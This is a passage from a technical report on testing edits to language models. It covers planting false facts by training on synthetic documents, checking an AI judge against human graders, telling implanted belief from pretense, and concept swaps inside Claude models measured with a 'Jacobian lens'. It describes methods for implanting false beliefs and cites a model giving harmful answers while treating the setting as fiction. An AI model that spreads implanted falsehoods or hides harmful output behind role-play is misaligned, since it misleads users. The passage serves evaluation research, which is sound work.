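| Score if silence counts as the true version | 30/100 = 30% | 60/100 = 60% |

Model A scores higher under one rule and model B under the other, even though B uses the implanted fact twice as often. A tester should therefore report all three counts. If the judge could resolve every silent answer, A's score could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and B's from 60% to 70%.

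On direct questions about events after its training data ended, the unedited model declined to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the model trained on documents. The published scores include only the questions each model answered, so the two models' scores may cover different kinds of questions.

Dropping answers that don't mention the fact can also reward an edit for making the model bring it up too often, as plain training on synthetic documents does. In one example, a user wanted help with emotional scenes in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model added trial results for the drug from its implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced such intrusions by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports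 that using fewer synthetic documents or adding unrelated text makes the implanted topic less prominent in the activations, but that the answers then fit the false fact somewhat less well. A preservation check should include questions on unrelated topics and count how often the fact turns up.

A high Fermi score also doesn't mean the estimate itself changed correctly. One false fact is that traders unconsciously favor prices related by ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of northeastern US graduate programs combining psychology and quantitative finance. Such programs might be more popular if the claim were true. The model trained on documents cited the Fibonacci effect and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which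 didn't use the fact.

The judge's instructions require specific claims from the false scenario, so mentioning the Fibonacci effect matters more than the dollar figure. If a model raised a bakery's maintenance budget without giving a temperature, its answer would be ambiguous. The test therefore measures whether the model mentions the fact in its reasoning, which is only part of a ripple effect. To test the rest, one could sample many estimates before and after the edit and check whether they move in the expected direction, though the scenario doesn't determine how far they should move.

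### Checking the judge against people

Slocum and colleagues don't report how often human readers agreed with Claude's grades, so the scores contain an unknown amount of grading error. The judge seems to have needed correcting, because the Fermi version of its instructions labels the rule about silence an "IMPORTANT CHANGE" and lists "red flags for over-aggressive grading", including treating an answer as evidence for the true fact merely because it discusses equipment. The correction was sensible, but it means the scores depend on the wording of the instructions.

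The judge has both scenarios and only has to match the answer to one of them, which is easier than rating a free passage. Human readers in the study by Rosati and colleagues agreed with each other much more when checking a passage against a single claim than when rating it overall. It is therefore practical to check the judge against people here. Two readers could grade a few hundred answers, including those the judge called ambiguous, without knowing which method produced each one.

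The tester should report alpha, as Rosati and colleagues did, because raw agreement includes agreement by chance and would make the judge look too reliable. If the judge and a reader each choose the false version for 80% of the answers, they would agree on 68% by chance, so agreement on 84% would give an alpha of only 0.5.

Each editing method needs this check separately, because the judge might make more mistakes on long, confident answers from one method than on short answers from another. If it makes the same mistakes about every method, the comparison may still be sound. Claude models also wrote the system prompts and most of the training documents, so it would be worth repeating some of the grading with an unrelated model. Grading errors probably don't explain the large differences between prompting and document training under challenge, but they could easily explain small ones.

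The two-scenario method can be used when neither scenario is true. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* implanted a speculative scenario about the future and compared it with a second invented one, set in 2027, in which a fictional consortium decides that language models are not moral persons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which scenario each answer fitted better. For Ruth, the tester could write one scenario with the door locked and another with it open. If the model writes that she "put the parcel down and waited", the judge should be able to call the continuation ambiguous, and the tester should count it.

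### Lasting beliefs and temporary situations

Challenges are meant to separate belief from pretense, but this is difficult. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* examined four tests from earlier work on synthetic documents. Two are multiple-choice, one with the true answer among the options and one without it. The third asks an open question, and the fourth has the model reason about which of two versions is true. The author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling, and it scored between 48% and 78%. The same model without this training, prompted to pretend the claim was true, scored 100% on all four tests. It scored almost as well when the author added either of two challenges to the prompt.

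Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they instructed a model to pretend. The model did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinize its reasoning. The two studies used different facts and wording, so a challenge may expose pretense in one setup and miss it in another. Slocum and colleagues also tried questions for which a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model then gave up subtle falsehoods and older news events much more often than the trained model did. This is better evidence, although it assumes that a model avoids harm even while playing a role. The researcher who ran the honey experiment doubts this, because the reasoning model R1 produced harmful answers while noting in its reasoning that the setting was fictional.

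*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that finding out what a model believes after this kind of training is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes. The tester doesn't have to solve that problem for Ruth's story, because the model only needs to continue the story as if the door were locked, and it can do that by pretending.

Resistance to new evidence could even be a mistake. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return the true scenario, models trained on documents gave up their implanted facts much more often. The unedited model also accepted many of the false facts when the search returned the false scenario. This sensitivity is a problem for someone who wants a fact to last, but a model needs it to follow a story. If the next sentence has the caretaker unlock the workshop, the edited model should write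 that Ruth can get in.

Challenging the edited model about the printed text is also an unfair test of an activation edit, because the edit doesn't change the text. If the tester asks the model to check its answer against the story and it then says the door was open, it has read the story correctly. That answer doesn't show whether the edit had changed the model's record of the door before the tester asked.

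A temporary edit still needs to last through irrelevant text. Slocum and colleagues surrounded their questions with up to ten distracting clauses, and this didn't weaken the facts implanted with documents. A tester could add similar distractions to Ruth's story by having her sneeze, check her watch and think about lunch on the way down the corridor. The model should still treat the door as locked when she arrives, unless something in the story has changed that.

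## Swapping concepts inside Claude: deciding what should change and what should not

After an activation edit locks Ruth's door in the model's internal state, the text still describes the door as open, so the tester has to decide whether each output should follow the edit or the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear case of this conflict in Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers swapped one concept for another inside the model and used common knowledge, such as how many legs an ant has, to determine the expected answers. Some outputs followed the swap and others didn't.

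The researchers had predicted this kind of split. In their account, the model keeps a small set of concepts in a form that many of its parts can use, much as some neuroscientists think conscious thoughts are available throughout the brain. Reasoning and answering questions about the text depend on these concepts, but routine processing does not.

### Exchanging two concepts

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. Adding that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, either now or later in the text. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labeled examples. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations h at one layer would change the final activations, at the same token and at every later one. They then average over tokens and over 1,000 samples of text:

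J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model has a matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token. Multiplying that matrix by J gives one row per token, and the row for "spider" is the lens vector for spider. Without the averaging, the lens would also pick up directions that lead to "spider" in one text but not in general.

To exchange a source concept s for a target t, they put the two lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute:

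c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives two numbers, c_s and c_t, which are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h. The function σ makes these two numbers trade places. Written out, the edit is

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

If the amounts are 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the edit removes four units of the spider vector and adds four of the ant vector. The rest of h stays the same. A double-strength swap removes and adds twice as much.

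The last formula also shows that a swap can't work when spider is about as active as ant, because c_s − c_t is then close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing. In that case, an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

In most tests, the researchers swapped the concepts at every token and in many middle layers. This makes it harder for later layers to restore the original state, as they did in the Othello model.

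### Spiders, ants and soccer

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the unedited Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider concept with the ant concept changes the most probable answer to 6.

This is better evidence than a simpler test in which the model thinks of a sport and then names it. Swapping soccer for rugby in that test made the model name rugby, but the lens vector for rugby is by definition a direction that makes the model write "rugby", so that result was partly guaranteed. The ant vector favors the word "ant", so the model has to do something more with it to reach 6.

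The ant vector may already contain a little of "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number.

We know that an ant has six legs, but that alone doesn't mean the edited model should answer 6, because the prompt still describes an animal that spins webs, which ants don't do. We expect 6 only if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. Similarly, "beer" was the expected answer in the belief stories only if the model numbered the drinks.

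In a clearer example, the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and answers with the Chinese word for "big". When the researchers swapped the English concepts big and bigger for long and longer, it answered with the Chinese word for "long". That is a bad answer to the question, but the swap should produce it if the model finds the opposite in a form close to English and then translates it.

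A larger test used 50 questions that each require one unstated step. The replacement concept was picked at random from the same category as the original, which prevented the testers from choosing only swaps that were likely to work. A swap counted as a success only if the replacement's answer became the model's most probable output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

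The unstated concepts in this test were all single tokens. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, so the lens has no vector for him, and swapping the vectors for the first pieces of the composers' names doesn't change the answer. The researchers built a separate vector from passages that lead up to his name. When they swapped it for Beethoven's, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. A failed swap can therefore mean the tester had the wrong vector for a concept the model does use.

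### One swap, four questions

If the model has a single record of the country a prompt is about, one swap should change every answer that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concept of France for China inside the model on prompts about the capital of France, the language most people there speak and the continent it is on. Each answer changed to match China.

The answers should all describe the same country, so the tester can check them for consistency. An edit that only made "Beijing" more likely would fail on the question about language. But an edit that did nothing would pass, so the tester still needs common knowledge to supply the right answers.

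The swap uses the same two vectors for every question, so the tester can't tune it to each answer. The size of the swap varies because c_s and c_t depend on the prompt.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, which makes 12 possible swaps, and each swap was tested with four questions. The expected answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was applied at double strength. When a swap failed, the expected answer often still moved up the ranking.

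A consistency check should count the swaps that passed all four of their questions, but these totals count individual questions. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 trials on countries succeeded. If the six failures all came from different swaps, only six of the 12 country swaps passed. If the failures came from as few swaps as possible, ten passed. No trial on number words succeeded, so none of those swaps passed. Months and animals account for the other 34 successes, which could include zero to eight swaps that passed. The total of 76 successes could therefore mean that as few as six or as many as 18 of the 48 swaps passed.

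Gurnee and colleagues report the outcome of every trial, so a reader can compare the four answers for each swap and look for patterns in the failures. If a swap of France for China fails on every question, the edit is probably at fault. If many country swaps fail only on the continent question, the model may use a different internal representation to answer it.

A failed swap can be hard to explain. The number words, whose swaps scored zero, were only weakly active in the lens before the edit, and weak activity went with failed swaps across the experiment. The researchers suggest that the model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the set of concepts that the lens reads, or that it may use this set but in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number tokens. In either case, the swap may have had little to exchange, so we can't tell from the zero score which explanation is right.

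### A Spanish passage recorded as French

In the hardest case to score, the model read a short passage in Spanish that never names its language. The researchers then replaced the concept of Spanish with that of French at the question's tokens. The table shows the result for each task.

| Task | Answer that fits the swap | Answer that fits the text | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | French | Spanish | French |
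| Name a famous author in that language | A French author | A Spanish-language author | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Bonjour | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Franc | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | French text | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Does the passage switch languages? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question in nearly every trial and had little or no effect on the other two. Before the swap, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

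The answer "Bonjour" shows that the swap did more than change the language's name. If the swap had only relabeled Spanish as French, the model would have answered "Hola".

Researchers disagree about what to call these answers. Gurnee and colleagues count "French" as a successful swap. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the same answer a failure to report the language and call "Bonjour" an error. Both descriptions are accurate, because "French" follows the edited record, as a test of the record requires, but is false about the passage.

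The Spanish continuation has at least three possible explanations.

**The edit may have failed to reach what the continuation depends on.** The researchers edited the activations at the question's tokens but did not directly change those at the passage's tokens. When the model continues the text, it can attend to the passage, where the activations still fit Spanish. In the test with countries, most swaps succeeded even though the prompt contained the word "France", but there the researchers had made the swap at every token, including the one that names the country.

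**The model may choose its next words using a different record of the language.** It keeps some information in forms that the lens doesn't show. When researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "Python" rose in the lens ranking, but a probe for the programming language, with its lens directions removed, barely responded. The probe did respond to real Python code. A passage in the past tense also strongly affected a probe for tense, even though "past" stayed far down the lens ranking.

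**Continuing in Spanish may be correct.** The passage is in Spanish, and a good continuation matches it. If someone convinced you that a Spanish passage was French, you might name the wrong language when asked, but your next sentence would still have to fit the one before it.

The last explanation is compatible with the others. A model has access to the printed words only through its activations, so if it followed the text, some record of the text must have survived the edit. Experiments can identify that record, but whether following it was correct depends on what the edit was supposed to mean.

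### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The next test is to repeat the swap at every token of both the passage and the model's continuation. If the continuation then turns French, the original edit was too limited. If it stays Spanish, it becomes more likely that the model has a separate record of the language, especially if another probe confirms that the swap lasted.

A better test would edit the separate record. The tester could take the difference between average activations for Spanish and French passages, remove the part that lies along lens vectors, and edit what remains. If the model then continued in French while still naming the language as Spanish, that would be strong evidence that it has two records with different uses.

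Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this for two-step questions. They built a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the lens part produced the expected answer in 61% of 90 prompts, though it accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder produced it in 28%. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%, so most of its effect had come through the lens concepts.

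Their account predicts the reverse for the language of a continuation. Editing the remainder should change that language even with the lens coordinates held fixed. They don't report that experiment, and a negative result would be evidence against their account.

The tester can also use a text with no Spanish words for the continuation to match. Suppose an English story about a woman who grew up in Madrid stops just before she greets her mother on the phone. If the tester replaces the model's concept of Spanish with French and the model writes "Bonjour", then continuing a text can depend on the swapped concept when the text doesn't already supply the language. If the model still writes "Hola", it is using something else, such as the mention of Madrid.

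The paper's rhyme example shows that continuing a text isn't always independent of the lens. Given a first line ending in "night", the model planned to end the second with "fight". After a swap replaced fight with light inside the model, it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

The reworded-text baseline needs a small change here. Rewriting the Spanish passage in French would produce a French continuation, but it would also remove the conflict between the text and the edit. A closer comparison keeps the Spanish passage and adds a note claiming that it is in French, so the tester can see how the unedited model handles the same conflict.

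The tester could avoid the conflict by not mentioning whether Ruth's door is open or locked. But then the model may have no strong record of an open door, which would leave little to swap. In that case, adding the vector for "locked" at a fixed strength would be better than swapping.

### When no change is the expected result

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that the swap doesn't affect "automatic". They acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks count as automatic, and suggest that independence from the lens concepts could serve as an "operational definition" of automatic processing in a language model.

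The paper's main claim is that flexible tasks depend on the lens concepts and automatic ones don't. If "automatic" means "unaffected by changes to the lens concepts", the second half of the claim is true whatever happens. That is harmless as a definition, but it can't also be evidence for the claim. If the swap had failed to change the author's name, the researchers could have called naming an author automatic. A tester could excuse a failed edit to Ruth's door in the same way, by deciding afterward that walking through doors is automatic.

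They have evidence that avoids this circularity, the best-known part of which concerns line length. The model reads a passage with line breaks at a regular width. It then either continues the passage, states how many characters a line contains, or gives the first letter of that number. All three tasks use the line length, but only the last two require the model to use it explicitly to answer a question.

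In one passage, the model answered "46" and "F", the first letter of "forty-six". Inside the model, the researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token. The answers became "65" and "S", while the line break stayed where it was. The exact counterpart of 46 is 66, so a scorer who required the exact number would have marked "65" wrong. The results were similar across 11 passages.

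This is more than a matter of definition, because the lens readings already differed between tasks before any edit. Numbers were almost absent from the lens when the model was only continuing the passage. They appeared when it had to state the length, and at even more tokens when it had to find the first letter. The researchers could therefore predict from the unedited run that a swap would not move the line break.

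However, the unmoved line break is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost no numbers were active, so the swap had little to exchange, and an edit that did nothing would have given the same result. Swapping at every token could also leave the break unmoved. Suppose the model decides where to break a line by comparing its length with the lines above. If those lines are 46 characters long, the swap changes their recorded length to 66. When the current line reaches 46 characters, the swap changes that to 66 as well, so the two still match and the line should break in the same place.

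The belief stories had the same feature, where changing both matching numbers did not change the answer. A stronger test would change only the recorded length of the earlier lines. If the model uses that record, the next line should be about 20 characters too long.

The question about switching languages has a similar weakness. The passage is in Spanish with a French sentence in it, and the swap would make it a French passage with a Spanish sentence. Both versions switch languages, so "yes" would be correct even if the model relied entirely on the swapped concepts. Replacing both concepts with French would be a fairer test, because the edited record would then contain only one language.

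The lens reading doesn't reliably predict the result of a swap either. The lens showed "Spanish" in every language task, including those the swap didn't affect. So a concept's presence in the reading doesn't predict that swapping it will work, though its absence may predict that the swap will do nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader test on 14 kinds of task, removing the ten most active lens vectors at each token instead of swapping two. Sonnet 4.5 still did well at judging sentiment, extracting answers from a text and answering multiple-choice questions. It did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks including two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, possibly because writing them down replaces holding them internally.

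This pattern fits the account, but some of the tasks seem easier to sort in hindsight. The researchers partly attribute the good multiple-choice results to the questions needing only factual recall. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also tests factual recall, yet performance on it dropped sharply. The researchers place TriviaQA among tasks that require recall or writing based on inferred content. That difference would have been hard to predict from the task descriptions, and they say they can't yet tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will use the lens concepts.

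Researchers can use a distinction from psychology to sort tasks before seeing the results. In experiments, people can give an answer that a hint has brought to mind without awareness, while deliberately avoiding that answer is a sign of conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test using sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for France from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the naming task, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France when it should have avoided it. The difference held across 63 such items.

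Dehaene and colleagues proposed another such test, based on the finding that people need awareness to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, "river" always ends a list that begins with "violin", with a varying number of words between them. In preliminary results, removing the lens concepts made the model worse at supplying "river" after a long gap but not when the two words were adjacent. An equal decline in both cases would have been evidence against the account.

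The equivalent precaution for swaps is to label each output "should change" or "should stay" before the first edit. If an author's name labeled "should change" then stays the same, it would count as a failure, even if someone later found an explanation for it.

### Commentary and tests on other models

In a commentary Anthropic invited, outside researchers Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some concepts in the model have a special status. They are less sure that these concepts form a single system, and they doubt that the lens captures exactly the right set. The model might have one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on, while the lens has only vectors for tokens. If so, a swap could leave part of a concept in place, which would be another reason not to read too much into an unchanged output.

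They also point out that the vectors' wide influence may partly come from how they were found. The lens selects directions that affect what the model writes, so we should expect them to have large effects. This objection applies less to the change from 8 to 6, since the lens didn't select the ant vector for its effect on numbers.

Other researchers can run the swaps themselves, because Anthropic released its code. In one of the invited comments, Neel Nanda, whose Othello experiments appear earlier in this report, replicates some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also walks through a small example on an open model.

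In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tried lens swaps on several open models and compared them with their own method. To read a concept, iLens takes the activations at one token and runs them through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other tokens. To edit it, iLens calculates the change to those activations that would lower the probability of the source word to about 1% and raise that of the injected word to about 99%. It then puts the edited activations back into the ordinary model, with attention restored.

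They measure success differently too. For each word, they record whether it is among the model's ten most probable outputs before and after the edit, then compute:

score = ½ × (change for the injected word − change for the source word)

Each change is +1 if the word enters the top ten, −1 if it leaves, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model is about to name soccer, and rugby ranks 12th. The table shows how four possible results would score under this rule and under the stricter rule that rugby must come first.

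| Rank of rugby after the edit | Rank of soccer after the edit | Rugby first? | iLens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| 12 | 15 | No | 0.5 |
| 1 | 15 | Yes | 1 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model now names rugby, still names soccer, or names some other sport. A second version of the score uses probabilities instead of ranks and would separate these cases better.

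Banayeeanzade and colleagues also edit one layer at a time and average the scores over all layers. An edit that worked perfectly in a third of the layers and did nothing in the rest would score about 33%. The 70% that Gurnee and colleagues report comes from swapping in many layers at once, so it can't be compared with an average of single-layer scores.

In this setup, iLens did much better than the lens swaps. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, it scored 47.1% on questions with an unstated step and 26.3% when one concept had to serve several questions, compared with 14.2% and 4.1% for the lens swaps. The swaps had some effect on unstated steps in all five models in the main comparison, which supports the original finding. But when the models had to report an injected concept, the lens vectors scored almost exactly zero on all five, whereas Claude had done so in most trials.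 The open models are probably smaller than Claude, and editing one layer at a time may be too weak for this task.

Part of iLens's advantage may come from aiming directly at the next output word, which is the word the tester scores when the model names a sport.

The iLens score also includes only the injected word and the source word. It would not penalize an edit to the sport that made the model write "rugby" when asked for the capital of France. In the Spanish experiment, the score could measure the change from "Hola" to "Bonjour", but it does not measure whether the passage should have stayed in Spanish.
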